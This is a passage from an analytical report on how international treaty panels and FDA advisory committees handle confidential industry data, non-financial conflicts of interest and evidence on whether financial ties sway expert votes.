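Much of the data a panel would like to see is confidential. To estimate how soon the world can stop using a refrigerant, a panel needs to know how much each factory makes, what a substitute costs to produce and which trials failed. Competitors would like the same information, so a company will usually supply it only if the panel promises to keep it confidential.

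The promise of confidentiality creates a second conflict of interest. A panel member who works for a rival manufacturer may be impartial about a refrigerant, but once she has read the confidential file on it, she knows her competitor's costs. Recusing her afterward doesn't remove that knowledge, so the panel has to decide who may see a file before anyone opens it. Secrecy also weakens the panel's report, because outsiders can't check a conclusion that rests on data they can't see.

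The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has the most detailed rules. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons there, and they may see process diagrams and customer lists. Because the inspectors are OPCW employees, protecting this information is easier for the OPCW than for a panel whose members have jobs in industry. The Stockholm Convention's review committee has a code of a few pages, and the ozone treaty relies largely on a decision from 1989.

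### Who decides what is secret

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* treats information as confidential if the government that supplied it designates it so. A company therefore depends on its government to claim confidentiality. The OPCW's director-general can also label information confidential if a leak could harm the state concerned or the treaty's implementation.

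Under its confidentiality policy, the OPCW (2017) classifies information at three levels according to the harm a leak would do. Unpublished details of a production process might be "protected", the middle level. A list of customers and the quantities each one bought would probably be "highly protected". Officials also consider whether disclosure would give a company or anyone else a selective advantage.

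Senior OPCW staff and governments that hold the information can ask for a lower confidentiality level if they have a clear operational need. The government that supplied the information must agree in writing, and its label lasts indefinitely unless that government sets an end date. It may not use the label to hide a breach of the treaty or to withhold data that the treaty entitles other parties to see.

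The Stockholm Convention's *Draft code of practice for the treatment of confidential information* (2008), which the secretariat reissued in 2010 without the word "draft", allows a manufacturer attending as an observer to claim confidentiality itself. The manufacturer must give its reasons, and the secretariat or the committee's chair then discusses the claim with it. If they can't agree, the manufacturer may withdraw the information. The committee may therefore lose evidence by rejecting a claim, which gives a chair who badly needs the figures a reason to accept a weak one.

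The code also bars secrecy on certain subjects, which it identifies by where they appear in the treaty's annexes. A company may keep secret how much of a chemical it makes and what a substitute would cost, but not how much of the chemical escapes into the environment, how toxic it is or what risks the substitute poses.

Governments report every year to the Ozone Secretariat on their production, imports and exports of each controlled chemical. Under the Montreal Protocol's Decision I/11 (1989), a government that considers its figures confidential can require a guarantee of professional secrecy.

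### Who sees the file

OPCW staff, whatever their rank, may see confidential information only if their work requires it, and the OPCW records each time they open a file. It must notify a government at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities on that government's territory. Some documents stay locked up at the factory, where inspectors read them. Inspectors may not record trade secrets unrelated to the treaty, and they may have to change their clothes or leave equipment behind, because even dust can reveal what a plant makes.

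Any member of the Stockholm committee can ask to see a confidential file after signing a non-disclosure declaration. Members read it together in a closed session or individually, under supervision, at the secretariat's offices. The secretariat keeps paper copies locked up and sends them to members only if the company agrees. Nobody may send the file to an outside expert, which is a handicap if none of the 31 members can assess something in it, such as an unusual cost model.

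The code does not bar members from reading files supplied by their employers' competitors. Members may decline confidential information to avoid suspicion, but the choice is theirs. Under a better rule, based on the OPCW's advance notice, the secretariat could tell the company who wants to read the file and where they work, and the company could object. The chair would have to rule on objections, because otherwise a company could use them to keep out its most critical readers.

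Under a 1989 decision in the ozone regime, a party can see another party's confidential figures if it guarantees in writing to keep them secret. The decision does not extend this access to individual experts on the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP).

### What the public learns

OPCW inspectors may include only facts relevant to compliance in their reports. Where necessary, staff rewrite these facts in a less sensitive form before sending them to other governments. The OPCW can publish information about a state with that state's consent. Otherwise, its governing bodies must approve any release of confidential information to outsiders.

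The Stockholm committee may base its conclusions on confidential information but may not include that information in its reports. Where practicable, the company should provide a version without the confidential details. After the review, the secretariat returns the file or, if the company prefers, destroys it, so the committee may no longer have the evidence if a scientist questions the conclusion years later.

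### After a leak

The OPCW's director-general must investigate a breach of confidentiality when there are sufficient signs of one or when a government alleges one. The investigators consider whether the leak was deliberate, what damage it did and whether anyone gained a competitive advantage. The director-general can discipline staff, and can censure former employees, bar them from future jobs or cut their financial benefits. In serious cases the director-general can also lift their legal immunity. Governments may have to take legal action against a company that profited from the breach. But the treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a valuable formula cannot expect compensation from the organization.

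The Stockholm code contains no penalties and no procedure for investigating a leak. If a member told her employer about a competitor's costs, the secretariat could rely only on her signed declaration and any applicable national law.

The OPCW's best-known leak shows how hard it can be to enforce confidentiality rules, although it did not involve a company's secrets. In April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, Syria. A year later, a website published an inspector's unauthorised assessment of two gas cylinders found there. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), outside investigators interviewed 29 people and found that two former inspectors had broken the rules. One had given university professors a USB drive containing highly protected files. The investigators could not establish who had sent the assessment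 to the website, which is probably what a company would most want to know if its formula had leaked.

One of the two men appealed to the International Labour Organization, whose judges found that the OPCW had not followed due process when it censured him. They awarded him €20,000, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026). The judges did not consider what had happened in Douma. Al-Bab, a website that supports the OPCW's findings on Syria, argues that secrecy made those findings harder to defend. The OPCW had not named the outside experts it consulted, and activists who claimed that rebels had staged the attack used this to accuse it of selecting evidence.

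### Adding up the figures

A panel often needs only an industry's total output, which it can publish without revealing any company's share. Ozone researchers used this method before the Montreal Protocol. For the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982), an accounting firm collected figures directly from 20 companies, including DuPont and Hoechst, so no company had to show its figures to a competitor. The firm reported the companies' combined CFC-11 production for 1981, 632.6 million pounds, and how much of it went into aerosols, foams and refrigeration.

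The accountants did not verify the companies' answers, and they had to estimate other producers' output. More than a fifth of their world total for CFC-12 in 1981 came from assuming that Soviet output had kept growing by 18% a year since 1975 and that Eastern Europe produced 15% as much as the Soviet Union. They explained this in a note, but quoting the total alone would have made it look more certain than it was.

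When governments claim confidentiality for their data, the Ozone Secretariat must combine the figures of several parties so that nobody can identify any one party's, and it publishes a world total for each chemical.

This method fails when there are few producers. Suppose companies A and B are the only makers of a chemical, and the panel publishes their combined output of 1,000 tonnes. B knows that it made 400 tonnes, so A must have made 600. The published total hides nothing from the one reader who most wants to know. A third producer helps only if it is large enough:

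| Output in tonnes | Published total | What B can work out about A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 600, B 400 | 1,000 | A made exactly 600 |
| A 600, B 390, C 10 | 1,000 | A made at most 610, and close to that if B knows C is tiny |
| A 350, B 350, C 300 | 1,000 | A made at most 650 |

Even in the last case, B and C could pool their figures and work out A's output exactly. Anyone could also calculate it if a trade association separately published the combined output of B and C.

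The accountants' tables came close to this problem. One line covered four producers in India and Argentina, but both Argentine companies stopped production in 1979, so the 2.4 million pounds of CFC-12 listed for 1981 came from the two Indian companies. Either could have subtracted its own output to find the other's, but only roughly, because the accountants had estimated the total from earlier years.

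The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faces the same problem when it uses company data in the national emissions inventory it sends to the UN climate treaty's secretariat. The consultancy ALL4 lists the criteria for publishing totals that the EPA proposed in *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2014). At least three unrelated companies must contribute to a total, and no company or pair of companies may account for more than a set share of it. Nobody should be able to work out a company's figure by combining the total with other public data.

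If a total fails these tests, a panel can combine it with the totals for other chemicals or withhold it. A combined figure is safer but less useful, because a panel deciding on one refrigerant learns little from the combined output of ten. This is especially a problem in concentrated industries, such as the one that develops the most capable AI models.

### Checking a secret without spreading it

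The panel cannot use totals to check one company's claim. For example, a manufacturer might say that a secret additive stops its new refrigerant from corroding compressors for ten years.

A company could give the panel a summary of its trials that leaves out a confidential additive. Everyone could read the summary, but the company would decide what else to omit, and what remained might have too little detail to assess, as IARC found with some industry studies of glyphosate. The summary would be more trustworthy if an independent reviewer had compared it with the full file.

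Panel members could see the whole file in a reading room like the Stockholm secretariat's. This works well for a short recipe, but it is impractical when a statistician needs to reanalyse ten years of compressor data. A member who works for a rival company could also still read the file.

A chemist on the secretariat's staff could read the file instead and answer the panel's questions, such as whether any compressor failed before the fifth year. The panel's industry members could then use what they know to ask good questions without learning what the additive is. But the panel would have to trust the chemist's judgement, and the secretariat would need to find and pay someone who understands compressors. Having a second person read the file separately would make mistakes easier to catch.

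The panel could also ask an independent laboratory to repeat the test. The laboratory would not need to know what the additive is, and the panel could publish the results in full. The company might still worry that the laboratory would analyse the sample and discover the recipe. The OPCW deals with this risk by having its outside laboratories sign secrecy agreements and return or destroy samples afterwards.

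The OPCW also sends laboratories control samples to check their work. This caused confusion in 2018, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Britain. Russia's foreign minister quoted a confidential laboratory report that mentioned BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and he suggested that BZ was the poison. The OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample. A panel that uses such checks should describe them publicly in advance, so that a leaked page is less likely to mislead people.

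Repeating a test takes time and money. A laboratory cannot repeat a ten-year trial before a panel's next meeting, but it might run a shorter test under harsher conditions. For the refrigerant, it would probably be best for staff to read the original records and for a laboratory to run the shorter test.

### Leaving secrets out

The IPCC avoids most of these difficulties by using only evidence that its reviewers can see. This evidence does not have to come from a journal. An earlier version of the IPCC procedures allowed authors to use unpublished material if experts and reviewers had access to it and the authors justified including it. For its report on climate change and land, the IPCC offered reviewers copies of any cited literature that was not public. The biodiversity panel IPBES has a similar rule. A company would be unlikely to keep its data secret under such a rule, because reviewers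 may include its competitors.

The rule removes the second conflict, since no member sees a rival's secrets, and it lets outsiders check the evidence. But it also excludes any information that companies refuse to release. If the only company with a full-sized carbon capture plant keeps its operating costs secret, the IPCC's authors have to rely on published estimates, which may be far too high or too low. Companies are also likely to publish more about their successes than their failures.

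This loss is usually tolerable in a broad assessment, which has thousands of other sources. It is more serious for a committee that must decide whether a substitute works in a particular factory, because there may be no published evidence on that question.

### Publishing safety data

Many critics of secrecy would let companies protect their formulas but not their safety tests. Article 9 of the Stockholm Convention partly supports this view, stating that information on health and safety "shall not be regarded as confidential" (quoted in IPEN, 2025). American law similarly denies confidential treatment to emission data, as the EPA (2015) explains in its response to comments on its greenhouse gas rule.

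The argument for publishing the tests is that people who breathe or eat a chemical bear the risk, often without having chosen to. Independent scientists can check published tests for mistakes on their behalf. For example, the company studies behind JMPR's assessment of glyphosate would have caused less suspicion if they had been public.

Companies reply that safety tests are expensive, and that a competitor could use the published reports to get its own version of a product approved without paying for any tests. They also argue that a detailed report can reveal a product's impurities, which can show how the product is made.

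The first objection is a good reason to protect a company's investment, but not to keep its studies secret, because a regulator can publish a study and still refuse to let a competitor rely on it. EU pesticide law gives new studies this protection, generally for ten years. The objection is stronger internationally, because a competitor could submit the same report in a country that offers no such protection. Parties to a treaty could address this by agreeing to respect one another's protection periods. The second objection justifies removing details of the manufacturing process, but not the doses or the results.

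Someone still has to decide which details count as safety data. The EPA makes such decisions in advance for whole categories of greenhouse gas data, because judging each confidentiality claim separately would delay publication. A treaty panel could do the same to avoid negotiating with a company whose data it urgently needs.

The Stockholm rule prevents companies from submitting toxicity studies in confidence, but it leaves a large gap because it does not require them to submit the studies at all. To close that gap, governments would have to require the tests before allowing a chemical on the market, as they already do for pesticides, and then publish the results.

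## Non-financial interests, advocacy ties and strong opinions

A toxicologist who owns no shares and consults for no company can badly want a panel to reach a particular conclusion. She may have campaigned for years to ban the chemical under review, or built her reputation on a study that the panel now has to assess. She may advise a government that exports the chemical. Treaty bodies broadly agree that experts should declare shares in the manufacturer, but they differ on how to treat these other interests.

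### Where the rules draw the line

Under the guidelines UNEP publishes for the ozone panel (TEAP), a member's strong opinion "does not create a conflict of interest". TEAP and its committees should include people with different perspectives, balanced as far as possible. However, members must declare even unpaid positions, and this duty would cover positions at campaign groups as well as companies.

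The IPCC likewise offsets bias through its choice of authors, and it distinguishes bias from conflict of interest by whether a person could gain directly and materially. Even so, authors must declare any significant seat on an advocacy group's board and any expert testimony they are giving for an organisation in a court or regulatory case. These rules are hard to reconcile, because a board member of a climate charity seldom gains anything material from an IPCC report. On a strict reading, her declaration would rarely lead to a finding of conflict. To find one, the scientists who read it would have to rely on the broader test of impaired objectivity.

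The IPCC's Working Group I, which covers climate science, had earlier used a stricter interim rule. In October 2010 its co-chairs decided that a lead author could not sit on the board of an advocacy group. They also saw a conflict if a lead author issued a press release that prejudged the assessment, or if an author spoke for a national delegation. The IPCC (2011) described this rule in a survey of how scientific bodies handle conflicts.

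Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines, used a much wider definition of an interest. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a study of its guideline programme, NICE's code even counted "a clear opinion, reached as the conclusion of a research project" as an interest.

| Body | A strong opinion | A post in an advocacy group |
| --- | --- | --- |
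| TEAP | Not a conflict; balance it | Declare it |
| IPCC | Bias; balance it | Declare it if significant and relevant |
| US National Academy of Sciences (2011) | Usually bias, but total commitment to one view can disqualify | Usually no conflict, but leading a society with a fixed position may be one |
| WHO (2011) | Declare definite positions taken in court or regulatory testimony in the past three years | Declare it if the post involves defending a position |
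| NICE | Counts as an interest | Counts as an interest |

The cancer agency IARC has no row here, but it restricted Christopher Portier's role in its glyphosate meeting because a campaign group paid him.

The US academy allowed experts to review a body of literature that included their own papers, but not if the review's main purpose was to judge their own work or their employer's. A glaciologist could therefore write a chapter that cited her own papers, but the inventor of an emissions model could not help audit that model.

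### The Greenpeace employee on the renewable energy report

On 9 May 2011 the IPCC announced a special report on renewable energy in a press release that opened with the claim that renewables could meet close to 80% of the world's energy supply by mid-century, given the right policies. The full report came out five weeks later. In *IPCC WG3 and the Greenpeace Karaoke* (2011), Steve McIntyre, who checks climate research on the blog Climate Audit, traced the figure to a scenario whose lead author, Sven Teske, worked for Greenpeace. Teske was also a lead author of the IPCC chapter that assessed the scenario. The scenario had commercial backers too, since Greenpeace had published a version of it jointly with the European renewable energy industry's umbrella group. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, had written the preface.

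The chapter reviewed 164 scenarios and analysed four in depth. Teske's had the highest share of renewables of them all, 77%, partly because it assumed that the world would use little energy. Renewables would supply 314 of the 407 exajoules used in 2050. In the scenario with the lowest share among the four, the world would use 749 exajoules, and 314 would cover only 42% of that. The press release included these figures, but well below its opening sentence.

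McIntyre objected that Teske had assessed his own work and that the IPCC had not tested the scenario independently. He wanted everyone in the working group dismissed. Mark Lynas, an environmental writer, was also critical, which surprised many people. *An opening mind. Part II* (Curry, 2011) quotes Lynas challenging fellow campaigners to say how they would have reacted if the author had worked for Exxon.

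Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, defended the report in *Different views ensure IPCC balance*, published in Nature Climate Change. He pointed out that the German Aerospace Center had carried out the study and that a peer-reviewed journal had published it. He cited the US academy's rule on reviewing one's own work, since the scenario was one of 164, and wrote that the whole team had chosen the four scenarios. Other authors came from industry. Skeptical Science's *McManufactured Controversy* lists three contributors from Chevron and one from the Petroleum Corporation of Jamaica, who worked on the same chapter as Teske.

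Much of this defence holds up. Carbon Brief's *IPCC SRREN report reveals legitimate issues with the organisation's communications* (2011) criticised the press release but found no evidence that Teske had influenced it. But the academy's rule supports Edenhofer less than he suggested. Teske's scenario made up less than 1% of the initial set but was one of the four chosen for detailed analysis. Lynas had asked whether Teske took part in choosing the four. Edenhofer replied that no single author made the choice, which doesn't settle whether Teske was involved. Teske could have recused himself from the choice, and from the text on his own scenario, without leaving the chapter.

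Another problem had little to do with Greenpeace. The chapter's authors declined to judge whether any of the scenarios was plausible, according to The Economist's *The IPCC and Greenpeace* (2011), and the report's leaders could not make them do so. The press officers therefore publicised a number that the IPCC had reported but never really evaluated.

At a meeting in Abu Dhabi in May 2011, governments accepted the report's summary and adopted the IPCC's first general conflict-of-interest policy (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011*, 2011). Edenhofer cited the policy in a letter to The Economist. Pielke (2011), in *Why the IPCC Has Lost Trust*, called Edenhofer's explanation misleading at best. In July, Edenhofer's working group was still writing its interim rules, while the other two already had theirs. Governments did not agree on procedures for applying the policy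 until November.

The present policy would probably not have kept Teske out. He would have had to declare his Greenpeace salary, but the IPCC expects its author teams to include people with different affiliations. A campaign group gains mostly credibility from such a post, and the policy does not address this. On the day of the announcement, Greenpeace's *New IPCC report reveals* (2011) quoted Teske both as its renewable energy director and as a lead author. The IPCC could ask all authors, whether they work for Greenpeace or Chevron, not to let their employers use their IPCC title in publicity.

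### Should a belief count as a conflict?

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that a non-financial interest is not in itself a conflict of interest. A person can in principle get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares, but she cannot get rid of her training. A conflict also pushes judgement in a predictable direction, and it may affect far more than one person, as when a company funds much of a field. Conflicts need not involve money. For example, a reviewer assessing a relative's grant application has one too.

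Bero and Grundy's concern is partly practical. If every belief is a conflict, everyone has one, and institutions may decide they can only disclose conflicts, not manage them. They cite a Scottish judge who found a tobacco company's well-paid experts less biased than a smoker's unpaid ones, because the unpaid experts had devoted their careers to the subject.

Experience at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supports their caution. *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?* (Lenzer, 2016) describes how the drug maker Eli Lilly called the agency four days before advisers were due to review its drug prasugrel. The FDA excluded one expert over an "intellectual conflict" and admitted in 2009 that this had been a mistake. It could not name any adviser it had ever excluded for enthusiasm about a product. According to Bero and Grundy, every exclusion for an intellectual conflict led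 to a decision that favoured industry. Some of those decisions may have been right, so this doesn't prove that the exclusions changed the outcome. But if the FDA had worried about closed minds in general, it would surely have found some among a drug's supporters too.

Bero and Grundy are less convincing about campaigners. They class advocacy positions, including those of a researcher's organisation, as ordinary interests rather than conflicts. But Teske's job at Greenpeace meets their own tests for a conflict fairly well. He could have resigned, anyone could predict which way the job might bias him, and Greenpeace could publicise the result around the world. Colleagues also know which way a scientist leans once she has defended one side of a dispute for twenty years. Bero and Grundy argue that nobody can predict the direction of intellectual bias, because a scientist can become famous on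 either side.

Other researchers want non-financial interests to get more attention. *Understanding “interests”* (2025) points to growing evidence that beliefs, career ambitions and the wish to get along with colleagues can cause problems in medicine and research. *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* reports interviews with 98 reviewers and applicants in a French hospital research programme. About three-quarters raised non-financial conflicts without prompting, and half had experienced or suspected conflicts involving loyalty to a discipline. Few mentioned company money, but one reviewer explained that it should not normally arise in proposals of that kind. The interviews are good evidence of what worries people, but they don't show how often a decision went wrong.

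### Measuring allegiance

Psychotherapy researchers have measured the effect of allegiance directly, because therapists often test treatments they invented. In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) examined 30 meta-analyses (pooled analyses of similar trials) covering 240 trials. Two of the researchers, without looking at the results, recorded whether any author of a trial had a clear allegiance to the therapy, such as having developed it or trained the therapists. The team then compared trials with and without such an author within each meta-analysis.

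Therapies did better in trials by authors with an allegiance to them. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a good outcome with and without the therapy, was 1.31 times as high in these trials as in independent ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.66. If a therapy doubled the odds of recovery in independent trials, it would typically multiply them by about 2.6 in trials by allegiant authors.

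The effect varied widely, and in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses it was reversed. It was largest, at 2.39, where an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. There was no clear effect for cognitive behavioural therapy, or in trials where someone had checked that the therapists delivered the treatment as intended. A panel reading an inventor's trial can therefore usefully ask whether anyone checked this. The figure of 1.31 does not measure belief alone, because some inventors may get better results by delivering the therapy better, and some may earn money from teaching it.

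*Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?* examines a questionnaire that doctors use to detect depression. In studies by teams connected to its developers, the questionnaire detected a larger share of depressed patients than in studies by independent teams, with a similar rate of false alarms. However, in some comparisons the connected teams had also more often used an appropriate translation and checked the results against a diagnosis made within two weeks, which could explain part of the difference.

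Evidence on political belief is weaker. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to estimate how immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration beforehand. Pro- and anti-immigration teams produced similar estimates on average, but a significant gap appeared after adjustment for the researchers' disciplines and experience. Differences in the teams' choice of statistical models accounted for about two-thirds of the gap.

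Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, replied that a coding error had in effect left out 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the result. When they corrected the error, the effect was no longer significant. According to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they found no significant effect in 81 of 84 versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*. Still, a finding that appears in so few versions is weak support for a rule about panel members.

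None of these studies compares allegiance with payment in the same setting, so they cannot show whether allegiance distorts judgement as much as payment does. The psychotherapy trials still give a panel reason to be careful when an inventor assesses her own invention.

### Recusal for opinions

A panel that recused everyone with a clear opinion would lose most of the people who know the subject. Someone who has just finished the best trial of a soil treatment will have a view on whether it works. The remaining members would be people who had studied the question without reaching a conclusion or had never studied it. Experts who wanted to serve would also have a reason not to publish their conclusions, and companies could search their critics' articles for grounds to have them excluded.

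A narrower recusal avoids most of this. An expert whose own trial is disputed can explain it to the panel, then leave while the others decide how much weight it deserves. The US academy reserved full exclusion for rare cases, such as an expert "totally committed to a particular point of view" who would not consider contrary evidence. A National Academies report on the FDA's advisory committees treats a similar problem, "intellectual bias", separately from conflicts of interest. Such bias is hard to prove because an expert who has repeatedly rejected studies can look stubborn even if the studies were weak.

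### When balance works

Balancing a panel means keeping the experts on it and relying on them to correct one another. In theory, two experts with opposed aims can reveal far more together than either would alone, if each knows enough to challenge the other.

Balancing opinions on a panel is difficult when one side has many more experts. Suppose that 90 of the 100 specialists on a chemical think it harmful, 10 do not, and a panel has ten seats. If each side gets five, the panel takes half of all the doubters but only one in 18 of the others, so it can be much less selective about the doubters. Readers may also assume that the field is evenly split. If the panel seats nine and one, it reflects the field, but a single doubter may struggle to correct a mistake that the other nine share.

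Balancing a panel between opposing views can misrepresent lopsided evidence, even if both sides have plenty of good experts. If a substitute worked in 19 of 20 field trials, a panel that pairs an enthusiast with a sceptic may compromise on the phrase "results are mixed", which would describe the trials poorly. TEAP's consensus reports carry the same risk unless the sceptic records a minority view.

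Organisers can also balance members' affiliations without giving a panel what it needs. The renewable energy chapter had authors from Greenpeace and an oil company, but it needed someone whose job was to question each scenario's assumptions. Bero and Grundy suggest that prospective members of a grant panel write short statements about their background and how it might affect their judgement. The organisers would then change the membership if one perspective dominated, and publish a summary of the statements with the results. A treaty panel could easily collect such statements, but it could not always change its membership, because governments choose many of the members.

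### Experts who work for governments

A government scientist's tie to her employer is more like a company engineer's tie than like an opinion. She draws a salary, her ministry may want a particular finding, and she could end the tie by resigning. But treaty bodies can hardly exclude government scientists, because governments set up the panels and, in some countries, employ most of the experts.

What an expert does for her government matters more than whether it employs her. An agronomist at a public research station who tests soil treatments has a weaker conflict than an official who drafted her country's request for an exemption, even if the same ministry pays them both. TEAP's disclosure rules allow for this difference by covering work on negotiating positions as well as jobs. The IPCC's current form asks authors to declare official posts in government agencies, but no question specifically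 covers advice on negotiating positions.

These declarations are harder to make when the work is confidential. TEAP members who withhold details must stay out of related work, so a member who confidentially advised on her country's entire refrigerant policy could do little on the refrigeration committee. She would do better to ask for permission to disclose which subjects she advises on, as would a consultant with a confidential client.

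The government that nominated an expert may join the IPCC's and TEAP's discussions of that expert's conflicts. This is reasonable if the concern is a consulting fee from a company, but when it is the expert's work for that government, the government would be defending its own interest. It could instead supply the facts in writing and stay out of the discussion.

Panels try to offset national interests mainly by choosing members from different parts of the world. TEAP, for example, aims to draw about half its members from developing countries. This brings in knowledge of different climates and economies, but a country's location is a poor guide to its interests. Two countries on different continents may export the same pesticide, while one of their neighbours makes the substitute. Before each report, a panel's chairs could identify which governments stand to gain or lose most and have the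 disputed passages drafted by people who work for none of them. Experts from those governments could still supply national data and answer questions about it.

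## What studies show about conflicts and panel advice

Researchers have rarely measured whether conflict-of-interest rules change a treaty panel's advice. Most panels decide on their advice by consensus, so there are few votes to compare, and several keep their members' declarations secret. The best data therefore come from medicine, especially the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These committees' outside experts meet in public and vote on questions such as whether the FDA should approve a drug. An official reads out members' conflicts at the start of the meeting, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without company ties.

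### Votes on American drug committees

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 meetings of 16 FDA committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting expert had declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only about 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal. Peter Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure.

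The vote analysis covered 76 meetings with a yes-or-no question about a particular drug. Excluding the votes of everyone with a conflict made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes, and more favourable at eight, but it never changed which side had the majority.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds because the recount assumes that the other members would have voted the same way if their conflicted colleagues had been absent. If a cardiologist who consults for the drug's maker persuaded four others before the vote, removing her vote would still leave theirs in the count. The result also does not hold for every meeting. At a 2005 meeting outside the sample, a committee considered three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Experts who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for experts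 without conflicts. Without the conflicted votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market.

Lurie and colleagues compared members at the same meeting and found that those with any company tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one. Oddly, the effect came from members with ties to competitors, who were 1.20 times as likely to support it. Ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings could be used for that comparison, too few to rule out an effect.

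The FDA objected that a competitor's consultant who votes for the drug is voting against her client's interest. It then paid for a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which added committees on medical devices and biological products and extended the data to early 2008. The researchers found no evidence that members tended to vote for their own financial interests. Votes against a client's interest could still reflect a friendlier attitude to the industry, which Lurie and colleagues had suggested might go with working for any drug company. Most panels would call that attitude a bias rather than a conflict of interest.

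*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members whose only ties were to the drug's maker (the sponsor) from members who also had ties to the sponsor's competitors. The figures in the last column below are based on an assumed 60% chance that a member with no ties votes for the drug.

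| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | Chance of such a vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (could easily be chance) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

FDA advisory committee members who were shareholders or paid speakers and had ties only to the sponsor favoured it more often, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016).

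The pattern makes sense, because an expert with five clients gains little when one of them beats another. But the figures do not show that ties to several clients are harmless. Judging by the p-values, the true odds ratio for members with ties on both sides could be 1.49 or higher. The data also include only members the FDA had allowed to vote. If its staff had already excluded those with the most serious conflicts, ties could have a larger effect on a panel that does not screen its members.

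Some ties are not conflicts under American law but might still make a reasonable person doubt a member's impartiality. The FDA can let members with such ties vote without telling the public. The consumer group CSPI (2024) described a study of such cases at meetings between 2008 and 2014. The researchers found no association between these ties and members' votes, but the study was too small to detect a modest one.

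### Pooling the studies

In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies of committee reports, treatment guidelines, editorials and other articles. Committees with at least one conflicted member favoured the drug or device 1.20 times as often as committees with none (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.45). The ratio was 1.14 (1.07 to 1.21) for the 17,816 individual votes and 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) for guidelines.

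An unplanned analysis of all the document types together again gave a ratio of 1.26, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.44, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The results point the same way, and most are modest. The largest ratio, 2.62, was for editorials and other opinion pieces, but its interval ran from 0.91 to 7.55.

Their main worry was that 15 of the 21 studies compared documents about different drugs or different patients. A promising drug attracts more trials, so more specialists will have worked for its maker. It also gets more favourable recommendations because it works. Conflicts of interest would then be associated with favourable recommendations even if payments had no influence. Comparing members at the same meeting, as Lurie and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

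The reviewers found only one study of non-financial interests, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors recommended routine screening about twice as often as those without one, but the confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.92 to 4.77, so there may be no difference. Radiologists also earn money from screening, so the study does not separate the effect of their professional outlook from that of their financial interest.

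In a newer review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand describe the evidence on members' votes as mixed. The evidence on members of the public who speak at the meetings was much more consistent. Speakers with financial ties had 3 to 6.1 times the odds of praising the product.

### Did the company change their minds or choose them?

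The result for public speakers is among the largest in this literature, but it is weak evidence on whether money changes minds, because sponsors may choose speakers who already support their drug. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting, and a company is unlikely to do that for a patient its drug has made ill.

Companies can choose experts the same way. Suppose 100 specialists could advise on a drug. Fifty are enthusiasts, each with an 80% chance of voting for it, and fifty are sceptics, each with a 40% chance. The maker hires ten consultants, eight of them enthusiasts, and nobody changes their mind because of the money. The consultants would vote for the drug 72% of the time, compared with about 59% for the other 90 specialists. The ratio of these rates is 1.23, slightly higher than the pooled result for committee reports, and the odds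 ratio is 1.8, higher than Pham-Kanter's figure for members with ties only to the sponsor.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. If payment changes an expert's judgement, a panel can ask her to stop consulting some time before she joins. If the company hired her because she already agreed with it, ending the contract will not change her vote, and the panel also needs sceptics. Selection can distort advice even when every expert is honest, because a panel that recruits mainly consultants will mostly get people who already agreed with the companies that hired them.

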